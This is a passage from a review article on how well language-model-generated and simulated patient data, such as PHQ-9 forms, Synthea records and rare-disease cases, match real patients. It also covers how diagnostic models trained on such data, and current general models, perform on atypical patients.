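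Larger models did not reliably produce more varied patients. Within the GPT-4.1 family, the average distance between patients fell from 2.32 for the smallest model to 0.88 for the largest, compared with 7.35 for real people. In the GPT-4o family, the larger model was more varied. When allowed to reason before answering, three models raised the share of their totals in the requested severity band from about half to between 87% and 99%. But with reasoning on, these three and a fourth model still reported all nine symptoms in at least 87% of forms with totals from 15 to 24.

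None of the 52 combinations of model and prompt reached more than 57% of the variety found among real patients. The 17 models include GPT-5.4-mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro but none of the newest and strongest models, so the exact figures may be out of date. Still, the study gives little reason to expect newer models to solve the problem by themselves. For PHQ-9 totals from 15 to 24, GPT-5.2 generated the least varied patients of the 17 models, and the much older GPT-4o generated the most varied.

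### Supplying a real profile

Questionnaire answers are very different from the written cases that developers generate, so the researchers also interviewed simulated patients, using a fixed script that covered the nine symptoms in turn. Another model then rated each symptom from the transcript. When the researchers specified only the patients' severity, this model found all eight symptoms other than suicidal thoughts in 97.5% to 100% of interviews, compared with 49% to 85% of real people with the same total scores.

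The researchers then gave five models case profiles, each taken from a real person's survey answers, as private background. The average distance between patients rose from 0.36–1.01 to 3.30–4.91, which is half to two thirds of the variety in the profiles themselves. The rater judged about 85% of the symptoms marked absent in the profiles to be absent in the generated patients.

Much of the remaining loss seems to come from how the models word mild symptoms. Five graduate students without clinical training rated a sample of 64 transcripts. When the profile listed a symptom as present on only "several days", the students rated it higher in 75% of cases, and the model rater did so in 91%. The model rater therefore accounts for only part of the error.

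Real profiles may be unavailable for the same reasons as real records, so the researchers also drew profiles from a statistical model fitted to older survey answers. These profiles restored a similar amount of variety. The model assumes that symptoms are independent once a person's overall severity is known, so it doesn't reproduce the specific link between poor sleep and tiredness. The result still supports Chen and colleagues' method of sampling a profile before a language model writes the case.

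Missing variety also weakens tests of diagnostic systems. The researchers treated their interviewer and rater as a single assessment agent and scored it against what each patient had been told. Patients with real profiles lacked 18.8% of the first eight symptoms. For these patients, the agent was right about whether a symptom was present 96% to 98% of the time, while an agent that always answered "present" would have scored 81%. Patients who knew only their severity lacked at most 0.3% of their symptoms, according to the rater, so a test using them would not distinguish between the two agents.

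The same patients made the agent look worse at judging severity. It put 42% to 61% of patients with real profiles in the correct band, but only 20% to 26% of those given a severity label. Nearly all patients with a label below "severe" described themselves as more ill than the label implied, and the scoring counted this as the agent's mistake. A developer could waste effort correcting an agent that had understood its patients.

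These interview results come from one script and one assessment agent, which the researchers built themselves. Other simulators allow longer and freer conversations, which might reveal more differences between patients. The study also covers only psychiatric symptoms, which patients report themselves. A generator could make other kinds of errors with diseases that involve blood tests and scans.

### Missing outcomes in Synthea

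*The validity of synthetic clinical data* tested what happens to Synthea's patients after diagnosis and treatment. It used a ready-made population of about 1.2 million artificial residents of Massachusetts and calculated four standard measures of health care quality.

| Measure | Synthea | Massachusetts | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up-to-date screening for bowel cancer | 68.7% | 77.3% | 69.8% |
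| Death within 30 days of admission for COPD | 0.7% | 7.0% | 8.0% |
| Complications after hip or knee replacement | 0% | 2.9% | 2.8% |
| Blood pressure under control after a diagnosis of hypertension | 0% | 74.5% | 69.7% |

The screening rate is close to the national figure. Synthea's flow charts work well for events that either happen or do not, such as screening. The other three measures, which concern what happens to patients afterwards, are all badly wrong.

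Of the 409 generated patients admitted for COPD, a chronic lung disease, only three died, whereas the Massachusetts rate would imply about 29. Counting every admission of someone with COPD, whatever the reason, narrows the gap. The paper's text then gives a death rate of 5.7%, but its results table gives 4.7%.

None of the 207 joint replacements in the Synthea data led to complications. At the real rate, about six would have, and the chance of seeing none is roughly 0.2%. The program probably could hardly produce them, since only pneumonia, of the eight complications in the official measure, had a code anywhere in Synthea.

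Synthea's outcomes are too good for some groups and too bad for others. Its surgical patients all did well, but none of its 241,311 adults with hypertension ever got it under control. In both groups, every patient had the same outcome. The researchers suspect a similar problem in how Synthea simulates weight. Among its artificial adults, 62.6% were obese, compared with 23.3% in Massachusetts, perhaps because simulated people who became obese never lost weight again. The researchers also point out that guidelines describe ideal care, so a simulation that follows them leaves out doctors who depart from them and the results for their patients.

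These findings concern an early version of Synthea with 38 disease modules, and later versions may have corrected some of the errors. Al-Ars and colleagues still reported uniform symptoms in 2024, which suggests that the broader weakness lasted longer. *Analyzing Medical Research Results Based on Synthetic Data* (Reiner Benaim, Almog and colleagues, 2020) reports that an earlier check by Synthea's own developers also found wrong figures for type 2 diabetes, including survival and the rates of accompanying diseases.

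Reiner Benaim and colleagues repeated five studies from an Israeli hospital, using artificial patients that the MDClone system had made from the hospital's own records. The large studies gave almost the same results. In one, with 4,677 diabetic patients, all 1,000 artificial versions reproduced the finding that one type of insulin carried a higher risk of low blood sugar in patients with low levels of albumin, a blood protein.

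MDClone's synthetic data were less accurate for small groups, partly because MDClone removes values that could identify a patient. In two small groups of surgical patients, estimates of the share who received a drug to protect the stomach ranged from 10.5 percentage points too low to 8.5 too high. Synthetic data derived from real records can therefore also lose unusual patients, who are easy to recognise, but MDClone can at least report how many values it has removed.

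### Demographic skew

Generated patients can also misrepresent the groups they belong to. In *Plausible Patients, Impossible Populations*, Keough (2026) had four inexpensive models fill in the PHQ-8 for 120 combinations of race, gender identity, income and relationship status. The PHQ-8 has no question about suicidal thoughts. Keough did not specify a severity in the prompt, but asked for answers that reflected the statistical likelihood of symptoms in the group.

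In every group that Keough could compare with survey data, the simulated patients' average depression score was too high, by 2.8 to 5.5 points. Among simulated patients who were not transgender, 18.2% scored at least 10, the usual threshold for considering treatment, compared with 7.5% of American adults. But none of the 14,400 simulated forms showed severe depression (a total of 20 or more), while a random sample of that many adults would include about 86 such cases. More than half of the simulated totals fell between 5 and 9, whereas most real adults score 4 or less.

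Part of the excess may come from the survey used for comparison. Its interviewers asked the questions aloud, and people may admit to more symptoms in writing. The prompt also suggested a clinical screening, where patients tend to be more ill than the general public. The excess was about one point smaller when compared with a recent survey in which people answered privately on a computer, but it remained in every group. About half of the excess remained when compared with published figures for primary care patients.

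The simulation also failed to reproduce differences between racial groups. In the survey, Black adults scored 0.33 points higher than White adults on average. In the simulation they scored 0.13 points lower, a difference too small to distinguish from zero. The gap between Hispanic and White adults disappeared as well. A researcher who used these patients to check a diagnostic tool for racial disparities might find none because the generator had removed them.

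Written records can show the opposite fault. In *Almost Clinical* (Sharoff, Baker and colleagues, 2026), two small open models wrote psychiatric assessments, letters, referrals and care plans for 12,960 invented patients. The patients covered every combination of a fixed list of characteristics, so each White British patient had two otherwise identical Afro-Caribbean counterparts. One model, Llama, mentioned marijuana 25 times in the White British patients' records and 1,189 times in the Afro-Caribbean patients' records, or about 24 times as often per record. For cocaine the ratio was about 3.6. The other model, Mistral, mentioned marijuana only 1.5 times as often for the Afro-Caribbean patients.

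To reconcile flattened scores with exaggerated stories, Keough suggests that racial bias may show up more in the words and narrative of a case than in the answers to a symptom checklist. No one has tested this on the same models. Earlier work that Keough cites found that GPT-4 reproduced demographic disparities in its diagnoses and treatment recommendations, so the problem is not confined to small models.

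### Plausible cases, unrealistic populations

Developers mostly evaluate simulated patients by asking clinicians whether each transcript seems plausible. A clinician who reads one case can judge whether such a patient might exist, but not how common such patients are. If a developer copied one real patient's record a thousand times, every copy would pass review because it describes a real person, but the set wouldn't show how patients with the disease differ.

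Keough's simulated patients usually passed a check of individual cases, but as a set they had the wrong average severity, no severe cases and the wrong differences between groups. Keough checked whether patients with a total score of at least 10 had low mood or loss of interest on more than half of the days, since a diagnosis requires at least one of the two. Of the simulated patients with that score, 97.3% did. The test is lenient, because about 90% would have passed if their answers had been drawn independently at the model's usual frequencies, and one of the four models did no better than that. Keough did not ask clinicians to review the cases, so the study shows only that they pass a formal rule.

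In *Almost Clinical*, a professor of mental health nursing who co-wrote the paper read a sample of the records. The patient stories seemed mostly realistic, though a trained eye could pick out faults. Some referral letters explained to other psychiatrists what an SSRI is, as a textbook would, and some entries mentioned "antipsychotics" without naming a drug. The link between ethnicity and drug use would be hard to spot by reading individual records, because a single patient who smokes marijuana is entirely believable. It emerged from counting words across thousands of matched records.

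A reviewer could notice some of these problems by looking at cases together. About half of real people with PHQ-9 totals from 15 to 24 have all of the first eight symptoms, so ten in a row with all eight would occur by chance about once in a thousand times. With the models' patients, it would happen nearly every time. But to notice this, the reviewer would have to count symptoms and know the real figure, and rating one transcript at a time gives them little reason to do either.

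Even statistics for a whole set can overstate how closely generated data match real data. *Plausible but Not Valid* (2026) compared language models' answers with those of people who had taken a Lithuanian survey about work, using a standard measure of whether two sets of answers have the same structure. For 10 of 37 models, the result was no better than shuffling the questions would produce, even where it passed the conventional threshold.

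For some groups, nobody can compare generated patients with real ones. Keough's simulated transgender women scored 2.7 points higher than the other simulated women, and the transgender men scored 3.4 points higher than the other men. These differences may be reasonable estimates or gross exaggerations. A US government survey asked adults about both gender identity and depression in 2022, but no public file contains both sets of answers.

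## Do diagnostic models trained on generated cases fail on real patients?

A diagnostic model can still be useful when its training cases misrepresent patients. A student who had seen only exaggerated cases of depression might still rank real patients correctly by severity but overestimate how ill each one is. To find out how generated cases affect a diagnostic model, researchers have to train one on them and test it, preferably on real patients.

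The results so far are mixed. A model trained on simulated questionnaires made far too confident predictions about real Americans, but a language model trained on generated cases of rare disease did as well as one trained on real case reports.

### Predicting one symptom from the other eight

The most tightly controlled of these experiments is in an appendix to *The Average Patient*. The researchers trained a logistic regression, a simple statistical model that converts a weighted sum of its inputs into a probability, to predict from a person's first eight answers on the PHQ-9 whether they reported any suicidal thoughts on the ninth. This tests whether simulated patients have the right link between one symptom and the others. The researchers stress that it does not predict suicide risk.

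Each of the 17 language models generated between 436 and 450 simulated forms for training. Most came from the one-line prompts that name a severity, and the rest came from a prompt to answer as an ordinary adult. The test set was 5,747 Americans surveyed between 2013 and 2023 whose first eight answers added up to at least 5. For comparison, the researchers trained the same kind of model on people surveyed between 2005 and 2012.

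| Total of first eight answers | People tested | Reported suicidal thoughts | Predicted by model trained on real people | Predicted by model trained on simulated patients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5–9 | 3,704 | 6.3% | 4.2% | 0.4% |
| 10–14 | 1,319 | 17.7% | 14.2% | 13.7% |
| 15–19 | 550 | 38.5% | 39.7% | 73.3% |
| 20–24 | 174 | 57.5% | 68.6% | 99.1% |

*The last column pools the simulated patients of all 17 language models.*

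After training on simulated patients, the model predicted that almost nobody with mild symptoms has suicidal thoughts and that almost everybody with severe symptoms does. It learned this pattern from the simulated patients. Among patients with PHQ-9 totals from 15 to 24, between 60% and 100% of those simulated by each language model reported suicidal thoughts, compared with about 43% of real people.

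The errors at the mild end matter most for atypical cases. Of the 3,704 people with totals from 5 to 9, about 233 reported suicidal thoughts, but the predictions imply about 15. A generator working from "mild depression" leaves out patients who think about death but have few other symptoms, and here the omission carried over into the trained model.

The calibration slope is a common summary of such errors. It equals 1 when predicted probabilities are spread as widely as they should be, and falls below 1 when they are too extreme. Training on simulated patients gave slopes of 0.17 to 0.27, while training on real people gave 0.83. Training set size doesn't seem to explain the gap. The real set was much larger, with 19,685 people, but pooling all 7,582 simulated forms gave a slope of only 0.25.

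The model's ability to rank people declined much less. This ability is usually measured by the AUC, the chance that the model gives a higher probability to a randomly chosen person with the symptom than to one without it. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5. The pooled simulated patients gave 0.792, and an equally large set of real people with the same totals gave 0.818. When each language model's simulated patients were tested separately, 16 of the 17 sets gave a lower AUC than matched real people, but the difference was larger than chance would explain for only five.

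The researchers then chose real training sets that matched the simulated patients on the ninth answer as well as the total, so that suicidal thoughts were equally common at each level of severity. The AUC after training on real people fell to 0.784, and real data no longer had an advantage. Performance had therefore been worse with simulated patients because their rate of suicidal thoughts was wrong. Their uniformity in the other eight symptoms, the main fault of simulated patients on this questionnaire, made no measurable difference to ranking.

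This is evidence against the simple view that any loss of variety damages the downstream model. But a logistic regression with eight inputs could hardly have shown such damage, because it adds up the effects of individual symptoms and cannot learn that an unusual combination means something different from the sum of its parts. A more flexible model can learn more from varied patients, so it could lose more accuracy when that variety is missing.

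The miscalibration was also easy to correct with real data. Adjusting the predictions using data from 1,000 real people brought the average squared error of the probabilities to between 0.097 and 0.106, compared with 0.098 to 0.100 for models trained on real people with matching totals. However, many developers lack the real records needed for this adjustment. Profiles drawn from a statistical model of the older survey did well without adjustment, with a slope of 0.81 and an AUC of 0.79, but that statistical model was also built from real answers.

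When the researchers added simulated patients to data from 100 real people, the AUC rose by about 0.04, but the predicted probabilities became less accurate. With 500 real people, the AUC rose by only about 0.02 and the probabilities lost more accuracy. Adding simulated patients may therefore help a clinic decide whom to see first but give it a worse estimate of how many of those people are in danger.

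### Symptoms that the reference does not list

Al-Ars and colleagues tested a different kind of gap in 2024. They trained two standard classifiers, naive Bayes and a random forest, on 5 million patients generated by their SymCat sampler. The classifiers had to predict the condition from symptoms, age, sex and race. Naive Bayes multiplies the probabilities of the separate symptoms under each condition, while a random forest combines the votes of many decision trees.

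Every case came from SymCat, so neither classifier was trained on a patient with a symptom outside the table's list for that patient's condition. The researchers then generated test patients whose conditions had up to five extra symptoms. They chose the symptoms that most often accompany the condition's listed symptoms in other diseases, and set their frequency to the lowest, average or highest among the listed symptoms.

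| Test patients | Naive Bayes, first guess correct | Random forest, first guess correct | Naive Bayes, correct condition in top five |
|---|---|---|---|
| No extra symptoms | 58.8% | 57.1% | 85.3% |
| Extra symptoms as frequent as the rarest listed one | 48.0% | 45.1% | 75.4% |
| Extra symptoms of average frequency | 31.2% | 28.6% | 56.3% |
| Extra symptoms as frequent as the most common listed one | 9.9% | 10.0% | 23.4% |

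One unlisted symptom can lead a naive Bayes model to the wrong diagnosis. Suppose a symptom occurs in 30% of patients with disease B but never occurred with disease A in training, so the model estimates its probability under A at 0.1%. If a patient with disease A has this symptom, the odds shift by a factor of 300 towards B. Several symptoms that fit A may not shift them back. A doctor would probably treat the unexpected symptom as a coincidence or a variant, but the training data contained no examples of either.

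The bottom row is an extreme case, since few references would omit a symptom as common as the disease's main one. The second row is more realistic, with a loss of about 11 points on the first guess. Part of that loss arises because the extra symptoms were chosen for their association with similar diseases, which makes the altered patients harder to diagnose for any model, even one trained on such patients. The paper doesn't include such a model for comparison, so this effect can't be separated from the effect of the training data. Its test patients are also all artificial, so its results don't directly show how often real patients have unlisted symptoms.

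Other results in the paper are erratic. When the researchers altered the frequencies of listed symptoms, naive Bayes did better with changes of 50% (69.6% correct) than with no change, but fell to 44.1% with changes of 70%. The altered test sets evidently differ in difficulty for reasons other than their distance from the training data.

Failure on atypical patients does not by itself show that the training data is at fault. The sampler often produces patients with a single symptom, so the classifiers had trained on many of them. In a further test where every patient had at least five symptoms, the accuracy of naive Bayes rose from 58.8% to 83.4%. Patients with few symptoms were hard to diagnose despite this training, because one symptom fits many diseases.

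Al-Ars and colleagues proposed a more detailed reference as a remedy. Medical experts at their partner company, Medvice, described each symptom's nature, location, intensity, timing and triggers for 55 conditions. When the researchers added symptoms, the accuracy of a Naive Bayes model trained on cases generated from these descriptions fell only from 82.0% to between 76.7% and 79.2%. A random forest fell from 97.4% to 73.0% in the worst case, although another table in the same paper lists its starting accuracy as 82.0%. The added detail probably helped, but choosing among 55 conditions is also much easier than choosing among SymCat's 801.

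### How RaDaR's training cases are made

The main evidence in favour of generated cases comes from RaDaR, the language model for rare diseases that Chen and colleagues trained on a mixture of real case reports and generated patients. Their generator is more careful than SymCat sampling. It starts from Orphanet's frequency labels, such as "obligate", "very frequent" and "frequent". The program ignores features that Orphanet marks as excluded and builds a case profile in six steps:

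1. It picks up to three features at random from those labelled obligate, very frequent or frequent. These become the patient's main complaints.
2. It converts the label of every other feature into a probability, and includes or omits each feature independently.
3. It replaces up to three of the included features with the broader term one level up in the HPO, as a doctor might write "abnormal finger" for something more exact.
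4. It swaps a few features for confusing ones from other diseases that share features with this one.
5. It deletes some features from long lists. With fewer than 10 features it keeps them all. With 10 to 19 it keeps either all or 80%, and with 20 or more it keeps all, 80% or half, each with equal probability.
6. It adds the main complaints back to whatever remains, and chooses an age that fits the disease's usual age of onset.

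The program makes 30 profiles for each disease. GPT-4o then writes them up as text in two rounds, first without the disease's name and then with it.

Steps 3 to 5 address several of the losses between a reference and a training set by producing vague descriptions, missing secondary features and symptoms of another disease. The confusing symptoms come from similar diseases, so they resemble the ones that impaired the SymCat classifiers, and a model trained on them may learn not to give them too much weight.

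The first step has the opposite effect. In the earlier example of a disease with five independent features, each present in 70% of patients, 17% of real patients have all five and 47% have three or fewer. If Orphanet labels all five as frequent, and the program picks three as main complaints and samples the other two at the correct rate, 49% of generated patients have all five, only 9% have exactly three, and none have fewer. The swaps in steps 3 and 4 would lower these figures a little. So the generator can produce a patient with odd secondary symptoms, but will rarely if ever produce one without the disease's common signs.

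GPT-4o's text is also only half of each training example. The other half is reasoning that ends in a diagnosis, generated by the much larger model DeepSeek-R1. When DeepSeek-R1 failed to name the right disease, the researchers gave it the answer, had it try again, and kept the corrected attempt. This should preserve more of the unusual cases than discarding every case that a second model fails to diagnose, though the explanation for such a case may be a rationalisation of the answer DeepSeek-R1 was given.

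### Training on generated cases alone

To measure what the generated cases contribute, Chen and colleagues trained three versions of a smaller model (14 billion parameters), one on only real case reports, one on only generated cases, and one on both. The main test used rewritten case reports held back from training. Each version could list five diagnoses, and its answer counted as correct if the right disease was among them.

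The version trained on generated cases got 39.08% right, and the version trained on real reports got 37.58%. Results on records from three hospitals followed a similar pattern. Adding generated cases to real ones raised accuracy by 7.31 percentage points for diseases with no real training cases, and the gain shrank as the number of real cases grew.

Accuracy also rose with more generated cases per disease, but with diminishing returns. Between 1 and 30 cases per disease, accuracy on the held-out reports grew roughly as the number of cases to the power of 0.082. At that rate, each doubling raises accuracy by about 6%, and going from 1 case to 30 raises it by about a third. On the hospital records, the estimated exponent was 0.056 (uncertainty range 0.013 to 0.100).

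These good results show that cases written from a reference can be useful for diagnosing real patients, but several features of the experiment make it easier for generated cases to match real ones.

The test gives extra weight to diseases with few published reports. It includes no more than three cases of each disease, so a disease with hundreds of reports counts no more than one with three. The real training reports are concentrated in the well-documented diseases, while the generator supplies 30 profiles for every disease it covers. Real reports would probably have looked better in a test with the natural mix of patients at a rare-disease clinic. The generated collection used for RaDaR was also about twice as large as the real one, so similar accuracy doesn't mean a generated case is as useful for training as a real one.

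The model's earlier training also matters. It started as a general language model trained on a great deal of medical text, perhaps including some of the case reports in the test, as the researchers acknowledge. Orphanet lists no features for some diseases, so the researchers generated no cases of them, yet training on the generated cases improved the model's accuracy on these diseases too. Those gains cannot come from learning the diseases' features, so the training must also have taught the model something more general, such as how to work through a case and to consider rare diseases at all.

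DeepSeek-R1 wrote the explanations for both the real and the generated cases in RaDaR's training data. If the smaller models were trained on these explanations, those given real cases and those given generated cases both learned from DeepSeek-R1's output, and they also started with the same medical knowledge. They could therefore score similarly even if one set of cases was much poorer than the other. The SymCat classifiers, by contrast, started with no medical knowledge and learned only from the table, so they had no way to make up for anything it left out.

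The full 32-billion-parameter version of RaDaR, trained on both kinds of case, also did well on records from four hospitals. Its five suggestions included the right disease for 66.92% of 211 patients at Peking Union Medical College Hospital, and for between 48.08% and 84.07% of the smaller groups at the other three. A separate analysis covered 113 patients whose rare disease had gone unrecognised over repeated visits. The model could make up to ten suggestions at each visit. It named the disease at an earlier visit than the doctors did in 61.06% of cases, and failed to name it in 13.27%.

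Chen and colleagues also ran a randomised trial in which 76 doctors diagnosed five real cases each. Those with access to RaDaR and the internet got 49.4% right, compared with 28.0% for those with the internet alone. But the doctors using RaDaR were highly confident in 65.9% of their wrong answers, compared with 27.1% for the others. The other doctors were not allowed to use any language model, so the trial cannot separate the effect of training on generated cases from the effect of having any persuasive assistant.

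### Patients with few of the listed features

*A Specialized Large Language Model for Clinical Reasoning and Diagnosis* comes closer to testing a model on atypical patients. RareMedSynthetic, the generated cases with randomly chosen distractors, made up 23% of the texts in the first stage of training its model, RareSeek-R1. The rest were 48,852 real hospital records, 30,101 published case reports, and 35,722 entries from textbooks, guidelines and encyclopedias.

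Random distractors are cruder than RaDaR's borrowed symptoms. A broken wrist in a child with a metabolic disorder is easy to dismiss because it doesn't suggest any particular disease. But the unlisted symptoms of a real atypical patient often have the same cause as the listed ones or suggest a related disease, so training a model to ignore random distractors may not prepare it for such symptoms.

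The researchers tested RareSeek-R1 on 4,306 hospital records held out of training. They used software to extract each patient's features and counted how many exactly matched the HPO's list for the confirmed disease. In 2,368 of the records, or 55%, the software found at most one listed feature. This count exaggerates how unusual the patients are, because it misses any feature the doctor described in words the software did not recognise. Still, it gives some idea of how much an ordinary hospital record can differ from the reference description.

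RareSeek-R1 performed well on these records. The right disease was among its first five suggestions for 78.7% of patients with at most one matching feature, 81.9% of those with two to four, and 84.0% of those with more. When the researchers gave it only the matching features, the figures were 40.1%, 72.1% and 73.4%. Patients with few matching features were therefore harder to diagnose from those features alone, but the model made up most of the difference by using the rest of the record.

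Some of that other evidence would not appear in a list of symptoms. In cases that RareSeek-R1 diagnosed correctly, a median of 23.1% of the findings in its reasoning had no matching HPO term. These findings included scans, operations, tests of organ function and past treatment. RaDaR also depended on such evidence. At Peking Union, its accuracy fell from 66.92% to 35.07% when it received only a list of features instead of the full record. A generator that works from feature lists leaves this evidence out or lets the language model invent it, so generated cases may differ from real ones most in the part of the record that helps diagnose atypical patients.

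RareSeek-R1 could learn how to handle patients who match the reference poorly from thousands of real records, many of them from the same hospitals as the test patients. Its success therefore shows that a model trained partly on generated cases can still handle such patients, but not that the generated cases helped. Across the fine-tuned models, the first stage of training raised accuracy by an average of 11.8 points on the internal records, 9.6 on records from other hospitals and 4.4 on a public set of feature lists, but that stage combined all four kinds of text.

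### Faces close to the prototype

Feng, Long and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Data Alone is Enough?*, compared generated and real training data for six image models that recognise 103 rare genetic conditions from children's faces. Most of the models had no help from written medical knowledge. The generated images are record-derived, because the image generator had learned from a few real photographs of each condition. The study therefore can't show what happens when a generator has only a written description, but it does show what happens when developers select for typical cases.

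The researchers used a collection of about 100 generated images per condition, ranked by how closely each face resembled the average of the real faces with that condition. They trained models on the top 2,000, 4,000, 6,000, 8,000 and 10,000 images overall, so that each larger set added less typical faces. They tested every model on real photographs.

| Image model | Trained on real photographs | Best set of generated images | 10,000 generated images |
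|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet | 6.9% | 7.1% | 3.5% |
| DenseNet | 15.9% | 11.5% | 4.4% |
| FaceNet | 9.9% | 13.3% | 9.7% |
| VGG | 11.7% | 10.6% | 7.1% |
| Swin-T | 14.3% | 12.4% | 5.3% |
| CLIP | 3.1% | 10.6% | 5.3% |

*Share of real photographs for which the first guess was correct. Guessing at random would give about 1%.*

Training on generated images gave better results than training on real photographs for three models and worse results for the other three. The scores for generated images are somewhat inflated, because they come from whichever of five training-set sizes did best on the test. The highest score, 15.9%, came from DenseNet trained on real photographs, and all the scores are too low for clinical use.

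The last column is more relevant to atypical cases. Going from 8,000 to 10,000 images added the faces least like the average for their condition, and accuracy fell for all six models, by more than half for DenseNet. Feng and colleagues suggest that the added images were redundant or of poor quality. Redundancy alone should not lower accuracy this much, so many of the added faces were probably distorted or no longer showed the condition.

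Some of the images far from the average could have accurately shown children with unusual features, but the ranking can't distinguish these from the failures. A developer who looked only at overall accuracy would reasonably discard the whole group, leaving a training set of typical faces. The study does not report whether models trained on that narrower set did worse on the real children who looked least typical.

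### Rare diseases and atypical patients

A set of generated cases can cover thousands of rare diseases and still contain few atypical patients with any of them, so the successes and failures above conflict less than they appear to. RaDaR's largest gains were on diseases missing from its real training data. The SymCat classifiers failed on patients with unexpected symptoms, and the questionnaire model failed where simulated patients had the wrong frequency of a symptom.

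An average can hide this. Suppose that 60 of 100 test patients with rare diseases are typical and 40 are atypical. Before training on generated cases, a model correctly diagnoses 15 typical patients and 5 atypical ones. Afterwards, it correctly diagnoses 24 typical patients and 3 atypical ones. Its overall accuracy has risen by seven points, although it has become worse at diagnosing atypical patients. That rise is about as large as the gain on diseases with no real training cases in Chen and colleagues' experiment.

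There is no sign that this happened with RaDaR, but the published breakdowns could not show it. Chen and colleagues divide their results by how common the disease is, how many real training cases it had, which specialty treats it, whether it is genetic and whether it affects several organs. These categories all describe the disease, not how closely a particular patient matches the Orphanet list.

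The choice of test patients could also bias the results in either direction. Doctors often publish a case because something about it was surprising, so the case reports may include a larger share of atypical patients than a clinic sees. But a doctor writing a report already knows the diagnosis and tends to select the details that support it. The hospital records don't have that problem, though every patient in them was seen at a specialist centre and had a confirmed rare disease. People whose disease looked so unusual that nobody ever identified it are missing from the test.

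To separate the two kinds of coverage, researchers would need to train one copy of a model on real cases and another on an equal number of generated cases of the same diseases. They would test both copies on real patients seen after the model's training data ends, so that neither copy could have read about them. Doctors who had not seen the models' answers would grade each patient by how many of the disease's usual features were present and how many unlisted features the patient had. The researchers would then measure the gap in accuracy between the two copies and check whether it was wider for atypical patients than for typical ones with equally rare diseases.

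Comparing the gaps, rather than one model's accuracy on two groups, accounts for the fact that atypical patients are harder for everyone to diagnose. None of the five studies above made this comparison. *The Average Patient* has properly matched training sets, but it uses a very simple model and divides the people tested only by severity. The RareSeek-R1 study sorts patients by how many listed features they have, but it does not compare its model with a copy trained without the generated cases.

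Most of the materials already exist. Chen and colleagues have released their training cases, the code that generates them, and a held-out test of 12,938 case reports. Counting the Orphanet features in each report would roughly measure how typical the case is and would require no new patients, although earlier exposure to the reports would still be a problem. If exactly one of the two model copies is right for 30% of patients, about 470 typical and 470 atypical patients would be enough for an 80% chance of detecting an accuracy gap between the copies that is ten percentage points wider in one group than in the other.

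A model trained on generated cases may perform worse than one trained on real cases. If that gap were wider for atypical patients than for typical ones, it would mean the model had learned the textbook form of a disease at the expense of its variants. If the gap were the same for both groups, the missing atypical cases would not explain it.

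## How do current models handle atypical and comorbid patients?

The general-purpose models that people now consult about their health learned from textbooks, websites, case reports and generated text, in proportions that developers rarely publish. If such a model does worse on atypical patients, we can't conclude that synthetic data caused the weakness. Textbooks alone could have the same effect, and so could ordinary text and pictures, because most people have typical anatomy, such as two kidneys.

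Atypical patients are also harder for doctors, so a convincing test needs matched typical cases and human answers to the same questions. Only one of the main tests has both, and it uses single medical images instead of full cases.

### Unusual anatomy

*6 Fingers, 1 Kidney* (Mayer, Kalinowski and colleagues, 2025) tested 25 models that can read images on 100 images of atypical anatomy and 100 matched typical ones. The test, AdversarialAnatomyBench, includes X-rays, scans and photographs of people with extra fingers, hearts that point to the right, and kidneys fused into one. The questions are simple, such as how many kidneys the image shows, so a wrong answer is unlikely to reflect a lack of medical knowledge.

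| | Correct on typical images | Correct on atypical images | Gave the normal-anatomy answer on atypical images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of 25 models | 71% | 28% | 59% |
| GPT-5 | 80% | 44% | 49% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 81% | 40% | 50% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 81% | 26% | 69% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 90% | 25% | 71% |
| Three medical students | 91% | 83% | 12% |

When a patient's kidneys had fused into one, the models reported two separate kidneys 96% of the time. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored highest on typical images but below average on atypical ones.

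A model that ignored the images and always described normal anatomy would score 100% on the typical half and 0% on the atypical half. Some of the correct answers on typical images therefore probably came from assuming normal anatomy, and the 71% overstates how well the models read those images. When the researchers wrongly told models to expect atypical anatomy, the gap reversed and the models failed on typical images, which supports this explanation.

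More reasoning did not help models with atypical images. Mayer and colleagues ran GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4.5 Sonnet at three levels of reasoning effort, and each model's accuracy on these images varied by only 1 to 4 percentage points. Within the Qwen3-VL family, increasing model size from 2 billion to 235 billion parameters raised accuracy from 71% to 78% on typical images but only from 25.0% to 25.9% on atypical ones. Warning the models that the image might show a rare case raised accuracy by 4 to 14 points for seven of eight models and lowered it by 6 points for the other. When the models could answer "Unsure", they did so for only 2.5% of atypical images.

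Mayer and colleagues don't claim that these perception results measure clinical skill. In a small follow-up, they asked three models to make clinical decisions that depended on the anatomy. This time the models did better on the atypical images, apparently because they tended to choose the more cautious option, which was correct for atypical patients and wrong for typical ones. A model can therefore score well on atypical patients without recognising that their anatomy is unusual.

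### Pairs of patients in intensive care

Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested diagnosis more directly in *SUP-MIMIC*, using intensive care records. They gave 13 models a patient's test results, vital signs and other measurements from the first 24 hours, and asked whether the patient had a particular disease. The test pairs patients in two ways. In a divergence pair, the patients have similar measurements but only one has the disease. In a convergence pair, both have the disease but their measurements differ widely. Convergence pairs are closer to the problem of atypical patients, although two patients can differ widely without either being atypical.

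A model got credit for a pair only if it was right about both patients. Scores ranged from 20% to 37% on divergence pairs and from 22% to 40% on convergence pairs. Answering yes or no at random would score 25%, and five models scored below that on divergence pairs.

The models answered "no" too often. They recognised between 23% and 50% of the diseases that patients had, and correctly ruled out between 69% and 85% of those that patients did not have. Part of the problem was that their threshold for answering "yes" was too high. GPT-4o's confidence ratings separated patients with and without a disease about equally well in the paired tasks and in a basic test of single patients, and lowering its threshold raised the share of diseases it recognised from 52% to 65%. The questionnaire model trained on simulated patients similarly ranked people fairly well but gave poor probabilities.

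Yu and colleagues also sorted 128,904 wrong answers using the models' written explanations. In 34.0%, the model addressed individual clues but failed to combine them. In 22.7%, it confused the main diagnosis with coexisting conditions. The rest weighted clues incorrectly or overlooked an important test result. These categories are approximate, because a model's explanation may not reflect how it reached its answer.

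The exact scores warrant caution. The diseases include sleep disorders and degeneration of the neck, which are hard to detect from blood tests and vital signs. Three physicians judged the measurements sufficient for diagnosis, but the paper doesn't report how often their own diagnoses were right. Some of the scores also conflict. Mistral-7B is reported to have recognised the disease in both patients in 28% of convergence pairs, but in only 16% of the individual patients in those pairs, which is impossible if the two figures cover the same patients.

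### What published case reports can show

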